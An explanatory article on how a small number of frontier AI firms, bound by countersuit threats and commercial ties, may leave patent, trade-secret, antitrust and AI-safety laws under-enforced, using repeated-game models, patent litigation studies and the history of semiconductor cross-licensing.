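# How concentration among a few frontier AI firms weakens legal enforcement against them

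## Which laws depend on one company suing another

Frontier firms, the few companies that develop the most capable AI models, are subject to many laws. Some are old and general, such as patent, contract and antitrust law and the laws on computer break-ins and accidental injury. Others date from 2025 and 2026 and apply only to these companies. Almost all of these laws depend on someone taking the company to court. Lawyers call this private enforcement when an injured person or business sues, and public enforcement when a regulator, a prosecutor or an attorney general (the chief legal officer of a state or of the United States) does.

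Many of the private claims against a large technology company belong to other large technology companies, which may have reasons not to sue. The defendant could countersue, for instance, or may sell them something they need. One company's decision not to sue hardly matters in an industry with hundreds of competitors, but it matters more in a concentrated industry such as frontier AI, where a few firms hold most of the business and most of the legal claims that arise within it. Most of the leading frontier AI firms are American, and American law governs most of their disputes.

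### Why the law leaves so much to injured parties

*Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), an encyclopedia entry on the economics of enforcement, traces the choice between private lawsuits and public enforcement to who knows which person or company did the harm. A buyer whose supplier fails to deliver knows whom to blame, and the prospect of damages gives the buyer a reason to bring that knowledge to a court. This may be why private parties do most of the enforcing in contract and accident law. The victim of a burglary often doesn't know who did it, so the state has to investigate. The same is true of many breaches of environmental and safety rules.

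*Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, 2011) lists advantages that scholars have claimed for private suits over enforcement by agencies. Victims are close to the violation, and those who work in the industry have the expertise to judge it. Their suits cost the government little and keep some pressure on companies when an agency loses funding, becomes reluctant to act, or comes under the influence of the companies it regulates. An agency can then use its limited staff on violations that nobody else has a reason to pursue and leave the rest to private plaintiffs. But the agency can't tell from a lack of suits whether the companies have nothing to sue over or are unwilling to sue.

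A suit that is never filed also produces no evidence. In discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. Burbank and colleagues quote the law professor Paul Carrington, who called discovery "the American alternative to the administrative state", since it gives private lawyers powers similar to a government inspector's.

Judges nonetheless tend to treat the decision to sue as the plaintiff's own affair. Justice William Brennan wrote in a 1983 Supreme Court case, *Hensley v. Eckerhart*, that for most private claims it is "of little public concern" if a plaintiff settles or drops a case that does not seem worth its cost. He made an exception for civil rights suits, because Congress had decided that the public as a whole has an interest in them. Antitrust law, which protects competition, is another exception. Justice Sandra Day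 O'Connor described its triple damages in 1987 as an incentive for "private attorneys general", plaintiffs who make up for a shortage of public prosecutors. A trade-secret dispute between two AI developers is an ordinary private claim in Brennan's sense. Leaving the decision to the plaintiff is usually sensible in such disputes, but less so if discovery would have shown that one of the developers guards a dangerous model carelessly.

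Victims often have the exclusive right to enforce a law, so nobody else may act if they don't. Officials also leave unenforced many laws that they could enforce. In the 1970s, Landes and Posner tried to explain both facts with one economic model in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, though they called these explanations highly tentative.

Let *h* be the harm that a violation does and *p* the probability that the violator has to pay for it. Polinsky and Shavell show that, if *p* is fixed and violators care only about expected cost, the right fine is *h*/*p*, because the expected fine then equals *h*. If a violation does $30 million of harm and one violator in three pays, the fine should be $90 million. Their formula concerns public fines, but the same arithmetic applies to damages in private suits and gives one reason for tripling them. The necessary multiple grows without limit as *p* approaches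 zero, and if nobody sues, no multiple is large enough.

### How a claim ends

A plaintiff who sues can still settle, ending the dispute by contract before a judge decides anything. In 2007, the motor maker Molon settled a patent suit against its competitor Merkle-Korff with an exclusive licence. According to the patent scholar Dennis Crouch, the licence covered more than a dozen patents besides the one in dispute.

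The release in a settlement ends existing claims, and lawyers draft it broadly. In one example from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, two men gave up all claims against a company and its associates over anything "from the creation of the earth through the Closing Date".

A covenant not to sue is a promise not to bring specified legal claims. Molon gave Merkle-Korff one in 2006, a year before the settlement, promising never to sue over one patent for any product that Merkle-Korff had made or sold in the United States up to then. A covenant can also cover future conduct if the parties write it that way.

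Releases and covenants not to sue look alike, and most settlements contain both. *Releases and Covenants Not to Sue*, by the law firm Weil, explains that a release destroys the claim immediately, leaving nothing to perform or breach, while a covenant is a continuing promise. If the other side sues anyway, the defendant can seek damages for the broken promise, chiefly the cost of defending the suit, though courts in some states want the contract to mention such damages expressly. According to the entry *covenant not to sue* in IRMI's insurance glossary, the claim itself survives under a covenant. Unlike with a released claim, the holder can transfer it to someone else, including an outsider (a possible plaintiff or enforcer with little or no exposure to the defendant), who may then be free to sue.

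Precedent is a court's ruling on a point of law that courts follow in later cases. For example, the New Hampshire Supreme Court held in *Pro Done v. Basham* (2019) that a person who breaks a covenant not to sue owes damages like anyone else who breaks a contract, and lower courts in the state now have to apply that rule. A settlement sets no precedent, so in a new industry the next plaintiff, who had no part in the settled dispute, has to argue the same open question from the beginning.

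### Three groups of claims

Normally, only another firm can bring certain claims against a frontier firm. The U.S. Code's *Title 35* gives the remedy for patent infringement to the patent's owner, and no official sues in the owner's place. Under *Title 18*, the owner of a stolen trade secret may sue for damages, and the US Attorney General may seek a court order to stop the violation. Theft of trade secrets is also a crime. But officials depend on the owner to report violations, because outsiders seldom know that a secret has been stolen. Only the parties to a contract can normally sue for breach, such as when a rival uses a model in ways its terms of service forbid.

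Rivals share a second group of claims with other plaintiffs. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation may sue for three times the damage plus a lawyer's fee. The United States may sue when it is a victim, and state attorneys general may sue on behalf of their residents. Competitors can sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, but consumers have to rely on state law. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, can also act against false advertising on its own.

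Computer intrusion law is in the same group. The computer crime section of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code lets prosecutors bring charges and lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a break-in sue. A private suit must involve one of a few listed consequences, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, or a threat to public health or safety. The statute also bars suits over negligent software design, so a victim has to show an unlawful intrusion, not just that the intruder's product was carelessly designed. A successful plaintiff can receive compensation and perhaps an injunction, a court order to stop, but not the triple damages available in antitrust cases.

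Injured people and the state can bring the remaining claims. A family that loses a relative may sue over the death, and consumers or attorneys general may sue over deceptive business practices. The newest laws in this group concern AI safety. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Employees who work on safety risks may sue if the company retaliates against them for speaking up. The act leaves other legal remedies in place, including those available to accident victims.

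New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. The New York State Senate's amending bill, in force from 1 January 2027, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and creates no private right to sue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the limits were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services also receives enforcement powers. A rival that learns of a breach can tell these officials, but it cannot sue over it under either act.

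These penalties punish a dangerous act whether or not it causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell point out that they can be smaller than the harm, because they need only match the *expected* harm. SB 53 describes a catastrophe as an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A $1 million penalty matches the expected harm from a violation that raises the chance of a $1 billion incident by one in a thousand, if the attorney general catches every violation. The penalty is too low to deter a violation on its own if the violation adds more risk than that or may go unnoticed.

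| Claim | Who can sue | Can firms sign it away between themselves? | Who is left if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Normally only another firm* | | | |
| Patent infringement | The patent's owner | Yes, for past and future infringement | Nobody, for those patents |
| Trade-secret theft | The secret's owner; the US Attorney General, for an injunction | Yes, as far as the owner's own suit goes | Federal officials, if they learn of it |
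| Breach of contract | The other party to the contract | Yes | As a rule, nobody |
| *Rivals and others* | | | |
| Antitrust | Anyone with an injury to business or property; federal and state governments | Past claims, yes; courts generally refuse to enforce a waiver of future ones | Customers, suppliers, other competitors, governments |
| False advertising | Competitors; consumers, under state law; the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Yes, as far as the competitors' own claims go | Consumers and public agencies |
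| Computer intrusion | Anyone with enough damage or loss; prosecutors, for the crime | The civil claim, yes; the crime, no | Prosecutors and any other victims of the break-in |
| *Victims or the state* | | | |
| Personal injury | The injured person or the family | No; firms can only agree which of them bears the cost | The victim |
| Consumer protection | Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and, under many statutes, consumers | No | The same plaintiffs as before |
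| Breach of California's or New York's AI safety act | State officials | No | State officials, with no private plaintiff behind them |

Two companies can also give up old claims against each other without signing anything, by letting the deadlines to sue pass. A victim has two years to sue over a computer intrusion, three over a stolen trade secret and four over an antitrust violation, although for intrusions and trade secrets the period can start when the victim discovers the violation. An unwritten truce is easier to end than a signed one, because either company can still sue over new violations.

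### Few firms, exposure and commercial ties

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field in late 2026. Meta and SpaceX's AI division develop competing models in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot do so in China. Morrison Foerster notes that California and New York both set the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" at more than $500 million in the previous year. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that a slightly larger group of 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, and that most such risk management was still voluntary.

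The number of frontier AI firms, their exposure to one another and their commercial ties can each weaken enforcement without the others. Discussions of concentration in this industry tend to treat the three as one, but simple arithmetic with invented figures can separate them.

Having fewer injured rivals makes a lawsuit less likely, even if each rival is just as willing to sue. If each has a one in ten chance of suing over a given violation and decides independently, the chance that at least one of fifty rivals sues is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent. With four rivals, it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

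Exposure is what a firm stands to lose if the firm it sues retaliates, in court or commercially. High exposure lowers the one-in-ten chance that each rival sues. If four rivals with a lot to lose would each sue only one time in fifty, the chance of any suit drops from 34 per cent to about 8 per cent. Assuming that every suit succeeds and covers the whole harm, Polinsky and Shavell's formula implies that triple damages roughly offset a 34 per cent chance of paying, but an 8 per cent chance would require damages of about thirteen times the harm. No statute in the table offers that. But an industry with few firms can still include a plaintiff with little exposure. A non-practising entity, for example, owns patents but makes no products that the companies it sues could accuse of infringement in return.

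Commercial ties are the business that rivals do with each other or through the same third parties. Google competes with Anthropic, for instance, but also invests in it and sells it computing capacity. These ties give a firm more to lose by suing a rival, so they add to exposure. They can also make it wrong to assume that each firm decides independently whether to sue. If all four rivals rely on one supplier who dislikes litigation, they may all hold back, and a lawsuit is then little more likely than if there were only one possible plaintiff.

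If frontier firms never brought the claims in the first two groups against each other, nearly all enforcement of patents, trade secrets and contracts between them would disappear, because hardly anyone other than the owner can sue. For antitrust, false advertising and computer intrusion, the loss would depend on whether outsiders learn of the violation and can afford to sue, and a competitor is often the first to learn of it. Some of the missing suits would be no loss, because companies also sue rivals to slow them down, and customers may be better off when two manufacturers stop fighting over patents. The worrying loss is of suits that would have stopped a company from harming people other than its rivals.

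## Why companies that can be sued back do not sue

A company with a good claim against a rival also has to consider how the rival will respond. Economists study this with repeated games, models in which the same players face the same choice many times and can react to each other's earlier moves. When firms hold back because each could harm the other and expects retaliation, economists call it mutual forbearance. They developed the idea to explain high prices, but it applies equally well to lawsuits.

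### The truce as a repeated game

Suppose that firms A and B each use some of the other's patented methods, so in every period each has a claim against the other. A suit earns the plaintiff *s* after legal fees and costs the defendant *h*, which is also what the plaintiff stands to lose if the other firm sues back. (In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, *h* meant the harm from a violation.) Both firms value money that arrives one period later at only a fraction *d* of what it would be worth now.

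If the game lasted one period, both firms would sue, because suing brings in *s* whatever the other does. In a repeated game, they can follow a different rule: nobody sues as long as nobody has sued before, but after the first suit both sue in every period. While the truce lasts, neither gains or loses anything. A firm that breaks it collects *s* immediately and then, in each later period, gains *s* and loses *h*. A payment of *x* in every period from the next one onwards is worth *x* × *d*/(1 − *d*) today, so breaking the truce doesn't pay if

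*s* + (*s* − *h*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≤ 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* simplifies this to

*s* ≤ *d* × *h*

If being sued costs a firm *h* = 100 and the discount factor is *d* = 0.9, the truce covers claims worth up to 90. A firm that sues over a claim worth 60 gains 60 now, but then loses 40 in every later period as the two firms sue each other. Those losses total 360 in today's money, so it does not sue. If the claim is worth 95, the firm gains 95 now and loses only 5 in each later period, or 45 in total, so it sues. Both firms would be better off with a lasting truce, because each suit costs its target more than it earns the plaintiff, but neither can rely on the other to pass up an immediate gain of 95.

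If the injured firm sues back just once and then returns to peace, the first firm compares *s* today with *h* one period later, which gives the same condition as the threat of endless litigation. The firms can keep the peace without a contract or even a conversation. But the condition includes only the two firms' own gains and losses, so if A's violation also endangers people outside both companies, that danger doesn't affect whether B sues.

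The condition must hold for each firm separately. If B owns so few patents that it could cost A only 30, then A will sue over anything worth more than 27, even if B would prefer peace. Chiou (2006), in *A Simple Theory of Defensive Patenting*, derives a "truce equilibrium" between two firms with equally strong patent portfolios when litigation is costly. Neither firm sues, which spares both licence fees and protects their investments in their products. Choi and Gerlach (2017), in *A Theory of Patent Portfolios*, find that "patent peace" is possible when both portfolios are weak, or when both are strong and similar in size, provided that competition between the firms' products is weak.

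A firm can also leave a truce by going out of business. The law professor Lichtman (2012) gives the example of the memory-chip maker Elpida. While Elpida sold chips, it had little to gain from suing over its patents, since Hynix or Samsung would have countersued over theirs. After it declared bankruptcy, someone could buy the patents without the factories and sue with no fear of retaliation. In the model, *h* and the threshold both drop to zero, so an outsider or a non-practising entity sues over any claim with a positive net gain.

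### When the ruling binds the plaintiff too

Even a plaintiff that fears no retaliation may worry that winning will set a precedent that can be used against it. If a software company persuades a court to read its patent broadly, other patent owners can more easily win similar cases, including cases against that company. This risk is greatest for companies that are sued often.

Let *k* be the cost to the plaintiff of such a ruling, counted once, when it breaks the truce. The condition for peace becomes

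*s* − *k* + (*s* − *h*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≤ 0

which simplifies to

*s* ≤ *d* × *h* + (1 − *d*) × *k*

If *k* is 100, the threshold rises from 90 to 100, and the firm also drops the claim worth 95.

A cost of 100 moves the threshold by only 10 because the ruling comes once while the claims and the retaliation recur in every period. If the dispute and the retaliation each happened only once, the plaintiff would weigh *s* against *k* in full, and the threshold would be 190. So the fear of a bad precedent should matter most in rare, large disputes over questions that no court has decided. It should also deter plaintiffs from seeking a judgment more than from suing, because a plaintiff who settles before the judge rules avoids *k* altogether.

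A precedent can help a plaintiff that never expects to be a defendant. In a separate working paper on non-practising entities, Choi and Gerlach show that an early win makes later targets take the plaintiff's threats more seriously. The plaintiff therefore has more reason to press the first case and can extract more from the first defendant. In the terms used here, *k* is negative for such a plaintiff, which might sue even if the first case loses a little money.

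| Who holds the claim | *h* | *d* | *k* | Sues if the claim is worth more than | Claim worth 60 | Claim worth 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival that the defendant can sue back | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 90 | Left alone | Brought |
| Same rival, also bound by the ruling | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 | Left alone | Left alone |
| Rival short of cash, which needs money now | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | Brought | Brought |
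| Plaintiff safe from retaliation but bound by the ruling | 0 | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | Brought | Brought |
| Outsider | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Brought | Brought |

### How many companies hold a claim

The truce between A and B works the same way whether the industry has two firms or two hundred, but a larger industry is more likely to include at least one outsider. Suppose that several firms hold a claim against the same violator, that the claim is small enough for the truce to cover, and that each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of being an outsider. With *n* holders, the chance that nobody sues is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 66 per cent for 4 holders, 48 per cent for 7 and 4 per cent for 30.

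With four rivals able to sue, the chance of a suit over a single violation is 34 per cent, whether each rival has a one in ten chance of being an outsider or a one in ten chance of suing over any given violation. But the two assumptions lead to very different results when a company breaks the law repeatedly. If every rival decides afresh each time, the chance that the company gets away with ten violations is less than 2 per cent. Being an outsider, though, is a lasting trait. There is a 66 per cent chance that none of the four rivals is one, in which case nobody sues over any of the ten violations and the company may notice that it is safe.

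The 10 per cent figure is made up, and the results depend heavily on it. If only one holder in a hundred were an outsider, the chance that nobody sues would be 96 per cent with 4 holders and 74 per cent with 30. The *n* in the formula is the number of holders of the claim, not the number of firms in the industry. An antitrust violation by one of four firms can injure thousands of customers, most of whom have nothing to fear from that firm in court, but only the four firms count for a trade secret claim.

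### Contact in more than one market

Two large firms usually deal with each other in more than one market, for example by competing for several kinds of customer while also supplying each other. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines when such contact helps firms cooperate, which in its model means keeping prices high.

*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998), a Federal Trade Commission paper, gives an example with two markets. In the first, two firms sell the same product at the monopoly price and split the profit equally. Either could cut its price slightly and take the whole profit for one period, but the price would then fall to cost and stay there. Keeping the price high is worth at least as much as cutting it if *d*, the weight a firm gives the next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 0.5. In the second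 market, the firms can react only half as fast, so the weight is *d*² and *d* must be at least 0.707. Firms with a *d* of 0.65 would therefore cooperate in the first market and compete in the second.

Now suppose that the firms answer a price cut in either market with a price war in both. If the two markets are worth the same in total, the two conditions, *d* ≥ 0.5 and *d*² ≥ 0.5, combine into one, *d* + *d*² ≥ 1. This holds when *d* is at least about 0.618, so the firms with a *d* of 0.65 can now keep prices high in both markets. The threat of a price war was stronger than necessary in the first market, and linking the markets lets the firms use the excess to deter price cuts in the second.

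Lawsuits work the same way. Suppose that A and B each have two kinds of claim against each other, one worth 60 and one worth 95, and that *h* is 100 for each kind, which makes the threshold 90 for each. If the firms treat the claims separately, the truce covers the first kind but not the second. If they treat them together, they compare a gain of 155 with a threshold of 180, and both kinds go unenforced. Deterrence can also come from outside the courts. A company that depends on a rival for an important supply may drop a claim that it would have brought against a stranger, because the supply relationship creates more deterrence than is needed to maintain it, and the excess can deter the lawsuit.

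Bernheim and Whinston also found that contact in several markets makes no difference when the firms and the markets are identical. Two claims worth 95 each give a total gain of 190, which exceeds the same threshold of 180, so the firms sue over both, just as they would over one. If the claims are worth 60 each, the firms would not sue even without the added contact. Contact helps prevent lawsuits only if deterrence is stronger than necessary in one relationship and too weak in another, so the number of places where two firms meet is a poor guide to how well they deter each other from suing.

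*Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* (Spagnolo 1999) qualifies this result, which assumes that a firm cares equally about every dollar. Taxes, managers' pay and limited access to finance can make a second loss more painful than the first. When they do, a fight in two markets hurts a firm more than twice as much as a fight in one, so meeting in several markets helps firms to cooperate even if the markets are identical.

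Thomas examined what happens when firms can't tell whether a rival has cheated. Suppose there are two markets, each with a one in four chance of a slump that looks just like a secret price cut by the rival. If firms treat the markets separately, cooperation survives in both with probability 9/16, in one with probability 6/16 and in neither with probability 1/16. If a slump in one market triggers a price war in both, cooperation still survives in both with probability 9/16, but it collapses in both with probability 7/16. Thomas's model allows more sophisticated strategies, but even with those, linking the markets sometimes adds nothing. Court filings are public, which partly protects a truce over lawsuits from such mistakes. Commercial retaliation is harder to recognise, because a supplier that delivers late may be punishing its customer or may be short of stock.

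The best-known evidence on the effects of multimarket contact comes from prices. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, a study of US airlines, reports that carriers with little contact did not coordinate their fares, while carriers that met on many routes coordinated them almost perfectly. Additional contact had an effect only where existing contact was low or moderate.

According to *The Effects of Multimarket Contact on Partner Selection for Technology Cooperation*, a firm can retaliate most cheaply in a market where it sells little and its rival sells a lot. A price cut there costs the firm almost nothing and its rival a great deal. If each firm sells a little in the other's main market, both can credibly threaten to retaliate. Research on airlines and on Spanish savings banks has found that this reciprocal contact reduces competition more than one-sided contact does.

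### When a rival is worth crippling

The model so far treats *s* as fixed, but a lawsuit can also win customers from the defendant, and each rival gets more of them when there are fewer rivals. Suppose that a claim is worth 20 and that a suit also drives away business worth 100, which the other firms divide equally. Being sued costs any firm the same 100, so the truce threshold stays at 90. The plaintiff gains about 23 with 30 firms, about 53 with four, and 70 with three, so the truce holds in all three cases. With two firms, the plaintiff takes all the lost business and gains 120, so it sues.

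In this example, concentration undermines the truce only when the industry is down to two firms. But the example assumes that the defendant recovers enough to retaliate. If a lawsuit could ruin the defendant or keep its main product off the market for years, it might be unable to retaliate, and the plaintiff would be nearly as free to sue as an outsider. This may be why Choi and Gerlach's patent peace requires weak competition between products, since firms that compete for the same customers have the most to gain from damaging each other.

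Theory alone therefore can't show whether concentration reduces the number of lawsuits. Concentration makes an outsider less likely and may give the firms more ways to retaliate, but it also increases what a firm gains by hurting a rival.

### American patent suits from 1978 to 1999

The most detailed evidence comes from patents. Lanjouw and Schankerman, in *Enforcement of Patent Rights in the United States*, analysed 13,625 patent cases filed between 1978 and 1999, which involved 9,345 patents. To see which patents and owners ended up in court, they compared these patents with a random sample of other American patents, matching each patent in a lawsuit with one from the same year and technical class.

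On average, owners filed 19 suits per thousand patents. Publicly traded American companies filed about 10 per thousand, compared with 35 for individuals and 46 for unlisted American companies, which are mostly smaller. Foreign owners filed only about 4. The number of suits grew almost tenfold over the period, but the rate per patent stayed roughly constant because the number of patents grew too.

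Owners with many patents were much less likely to go to court over any one of them:

| Number of patents the owner held | Chance that a given patent led to a suit | Share of suits that settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1.71% | 95.0% |
| 11–100 | 1.20% | 93.3% |
| 101–200 | 0.52% | 93.0% |
| 201–300 | 0.43% | 97.0% |
| 301–600 | 0.39% | 90.9% |
| 601–900 | 0.34% | 93.3% |
| More than 900 | 0.26% | 93.2% |

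The truce model predicts this if companies with large patent portfolios also have many products that others could sue over. Lanjouw and Schankerman favour a related explanation, that owners with many patents can trade them to settle disputes, as chip makers do in their cross-licences.

Trivial patents that aren't worth a lawsuit probably don't explain why large companies sue less often per patent. Lanjouw and Schankerman tested this explanation by counting how often later patents cited each one, a common measure of a patent's value. Patents in large portfolios received slightly more citations than those in small portfolios.

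The sixfold difference in the table still exaggerates the effect of portfolio size, because owners of many patents differ from owners of few in other ways. When Lanjouw and Schankerman controlled for other characteristics of the patents and their owners, growing a portfolio from 100 to 500 patents reduced the chance of a suit by only about a tenth. The effect was much stronger for small listed companies than for large ones. Lanjouw and Schankerman suggest that large companies have other reasons to cooperate, such as competing with the same rivals in many product markets.

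Lanjouw and Schankerman found that patent suits were less likely in fields where the four largest owners held a larger share of the patents. An increase of 10 per cent in that share (not 10 percentage points) went with a 4.6 per cent fall in the chance of a suit. They expected this, because companies in concentrated fields are more likely to meet the same opponent again. But their coefficients imply that the four largest owners held only about a tenth of the patents in an average field, so the result compares scattered ownership with slightly less scattered ownership. It may not hold in an industry where four firms have most of the business and the reward for crippling a rival is much larger.

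Once an owner had filed a suit, these differences almost disappeared. About 95 per cent of suits settled before the end of a trial, whoever owned the patent, and about 80 per cent of those settlements came before the pretrial hearing. In the few cases that reached a verdict, American companies won about half the time. The advantage of a large portfolio is that it helps its owner stay out of court. Concentration slowed settlement slightly, perhaps because disputes that reach court despite the pressure to stay on good terms are unusually hard to settle.

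Individuals and small companies sue more often but settle no faster. *Protecting intellectual property rights*, the journal version of the research, concludes that this puts them at a significant disadvantage, since each suit is expensive. The pattern is partly reassuring for legal enforcement, because small owners are less exposed to countersuits and bring claims that a large company might not.

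The study's main weakness is that its data omit disputes that never reached a court. *A Real Options Model of Patent Litigation* points out that the thousands of patent suits filed each year are only a fraction of all patent disputes. A low rate of suits in a concentrated field could mean that companies rarely infringe each other's patents, that they settle privately and the infringer pays, or that they tolerate each other's violations. Private payment still enforces the patent. Only tolerance matches the truce in the model, and Lanjouw and Schankerman had no data to distinguish it from the other two.

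They also did not match the names of plaintiffs and defendants across cases, so they know what kind of patent owner sued but not whether the same companies repeatedly faced each other in court or avoided doing so. They assumed that an owner's likely opponents were the companies with patents in the same technical fields as the later patents that cited the owner's. Courts reported only about 55 per cent of patent cases to the database, although the missing cases looked similar to the rest. All the suits concerned patents. Two companies can easily trade patent rights, but it is less clear what they would trade to settle a dispute over a computer break-in.

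### Later studies of contact and litigation

Later studies of contact between pairs of firms are less favourable to the truce model. Theeke and Lee (2017), in *Multimarket Contact and Rivalry over Knowledge-based Resources*, found that a firm was more likely to start a patent suit against a rival as the number of markets they shared increased. They accept that contact softens price competition, but argue that a rival in many markets can also profit from a stolen idea in many markets, which makes the idea more worth defending. In the model, contact raised *s* by more than it raised *h*.

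Diestre, Lumineau and Durand (2023), in *Litigate or let it go?*, tried to explain why earlier results conflicted. They studied 813 cases from 1997 to 2013 in which a company applied to sell a generic copy of a drug before the original's patents had expired. American regulation requires the applicant to notify the patent owner, who then has 45 days to decide whether to sue, so the researchers could see the claims that owners chose not to bring as well as those they brought. Owners sued in 533 cases and did not sue in the other 280.

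Across all the cases, contact between the two companies had no clear effect on whether the owner sued, but the effect varied with the kinds of company involved. Diestre and colleagues compared pairs with much contact to pairs with little. Contact raised the probability of a suit by 22.7 per cent if the applicant mostly developed original drugs, and lowered it by 5.2 per cent if the applicant mostly made generics. It also made owners that developed original drugs 65.1 per cent more likely to sue, and owners that made generics 16.4 per cent less likely. The last figure is based on few companies, since generics made up on average only 4 per cent of the owners' drugs in the shared markets.

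Diestre and colleagues use "mutual forbearance" to mean that companies hold back from copying each other, and a lawsuit is the punishment for a company that copies anyway. This differs from the truce in the model. More contact between companies should then mean fewer violations but more suits over those that remain. They found this pattern among developers of original drugs, where contact reduced the probability that a company would copy a rival's drug by 21.6 per cent. This kind of truce supports the law. Among makers of generics, contact went with more copying and fewer suits, which is closer to a truce that leaves the law unenforced. A count of lawsuits can't distinguish the two kinds of truce, because both can produce an industry with very few suits.

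Drugs are also a poor test of whether the fear of being sued back deters lawsuits. A drug usually depends on a few patents, and a generic manufacturer may own none that threaten the company whose drug it copies. In electronics and computing, one product can use hundreds of inventions that belong to competitors. Lanjouw and Schankerman found that the effect of portfolio size on litigation was nearly twice as large for other patents as for drug patents. They also cite a study by Deepak Somaya that found larger portfolios reduced litigation over computer patents but not over patents for research medicines.

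In the strictest version of the model, one lawsuit ends cooperation for good, but real companies may resume cooperating. *Dear Enemy* (Vasudeva, Jones and Leiponen, 2018), a study of companies that develop mobile-phone standards together, points out that earlier research explains why firms that meet repeatedly cooperate, but not how cooperation evolves after a conflict breaks out. Two rivals may even learn from an early suit what each can do to the other, and then reach a truce.

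## Cross-licensing in semiconductors

Rivals that don't want to rely on each other's fear of retaliation can sign a cross-licence, a contract that lets each use the other's patents. Neither can then sue the other over uses the contract covers. Chip makers have signed cross-licences since the 1950s while continuing to sue unlicensed companies.

### The terms of a cross-licence

A portfolio cross-licence covers whole blocks of patents, so the firms don't have to argue over each one. *Antitrust Analysis of Portfolio Cross-Licensing Agreements and Patent Pools*, a chapter of a 2007 report by the US antitrust agencies based on hearings with industry and academic experts, describes the usual terms. The licence normally applies in a limited field of use and for a fixed period. It often covers patents the firms obtain during that period as well as those they already own. Most licences require royalties,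 and each firm can still license its own patents to others. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a non-assertion clause, which is a promise not to sue over patents, serves one of the same purposes because it also protects the other party from infringement suits.

The field of use in a cross-licence determines whether it also protects other companies from patent suits. AMD, Intel's main competitor in processors, reported that its 2009 licence from Intel let it assemble and test chips for other companies but not manufacture chips for them. Without that limit, a company with no licence could have avoided a suit by Intel by hiring AMD to make its chips. Ziedonis (2003), in *Patent Litigation in the U.S. Semiconductor Industry*, notes that contract manufacturers could pass on patent rights to their customers unless their cross-licences prohibited it.

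In a 1997 study of licensing in chips and electronics, Grindley and Teece described two main ways firms handle future patents. Under a fixed-period licence, all rights end with the contract, and the firms have to negotiate again. Under a capture licence, each firm keeps the right to use any patent that falls within the period until that patent expires. Intel and AMD's 2009 contract captured new patents for five years, and the licence runs until the last captured patent expires. Since an American patent lasts 20 years from its application, five years of capture can rule out some lawsuits for 25 years.

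When one firm gains more from a cross-licence, it makes a balancing payment to the other. Suppose firm A sells $10 billion of chips that use B's patents, B sells $2 billion of chips that use A's, and each portfolio would normally earn a royalty of 1 per cent. A would owe $100 million and B $20 million, so A pays B $80 million. If B's portfolio were weaker and earned only 0.2 per cent, each firm would owe $20 million and neither would pay. A large manufacturer with few patents pays the most, because its sales expose it to claims and it has little to offer in return.

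Under the 2009 licence between Intel and AMD, if either company commits a serious breach and doesn't correct it within 60 days, the other can cancel the offender's rights and keep its own. If either company comes under new control, both lose their rights automatically. Anyone who bought AMD would therefore have no licence to Intel's patents, and Intel would have none to AMD's. A buyer would probably want to reach an agreement with Intel first, which gives Intel some influence over who can own its main competitor.

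A written licence can survive the bankruptcy of the firm that granted it, but an unwritten truce may not, as Elpida's case showed. After the German chip maker Qimonda became insolvent, its administrator tried to cancel its cross-licences under German law and charge the licensees royalties. A US federal appeals court upheld their licences, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2013), a business lobby that supported the licensees in court.

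### From the AT&T decree to the Intel and AMD licences

The US government helped start cross-licensing. In January 1956, AT&T, whose laboratories had invented the transistor, and IBM accepted court decrees that ended US antitrust cases against them. The two companies had to license more than 9,000 patents, mostly without royalties, according to a 1959 study by Scherer and colleagues that Ziedonis cites. AT&T licensed its chip inventions widely and got access to its licensees' later inventions in return.

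The decree may not have been AT&T's only reason for licensing its patents. Ziedonis quotes the economist John Tilton, who argued in 1971 that other companies would have used the technology anyway. Engineers changed jobs often, small chip makers readily infringed patents, and a court might have cancelled AT&T's patents if the company had sued. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation, found in the 1980s that chip companies usually ignored possible infringement of others' patents. One of his interviewees called the result a "Mexican standoff". These standoffs usually ended in a cross-licence, sometimes with a modest fee.

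Customers also encouraged licensing. IBM and the US government didn't want to depend on a single factory, so they typically required a chip supplier to share its know-how and patent rights with a competitor. Intel and AMD first agreed to share processor designs on a large scale in 1982, because IBM wanted a second source for the processor in its personal computer.

Avoiding patent suits became more expensive in the mid-1980s. Congress had created a single appeals court for patent cases in 1982, and the new court tended to favour patent owners. Polaroid then won a patent suit against Kodak that cost Kodak almost $1 billion and forced it to stop making instant cameras. In 1985 and 1986, Texas Instruments successfully sued Japanese and Korean chip makers over patents on the basic design and manufacture of integrated circuits.

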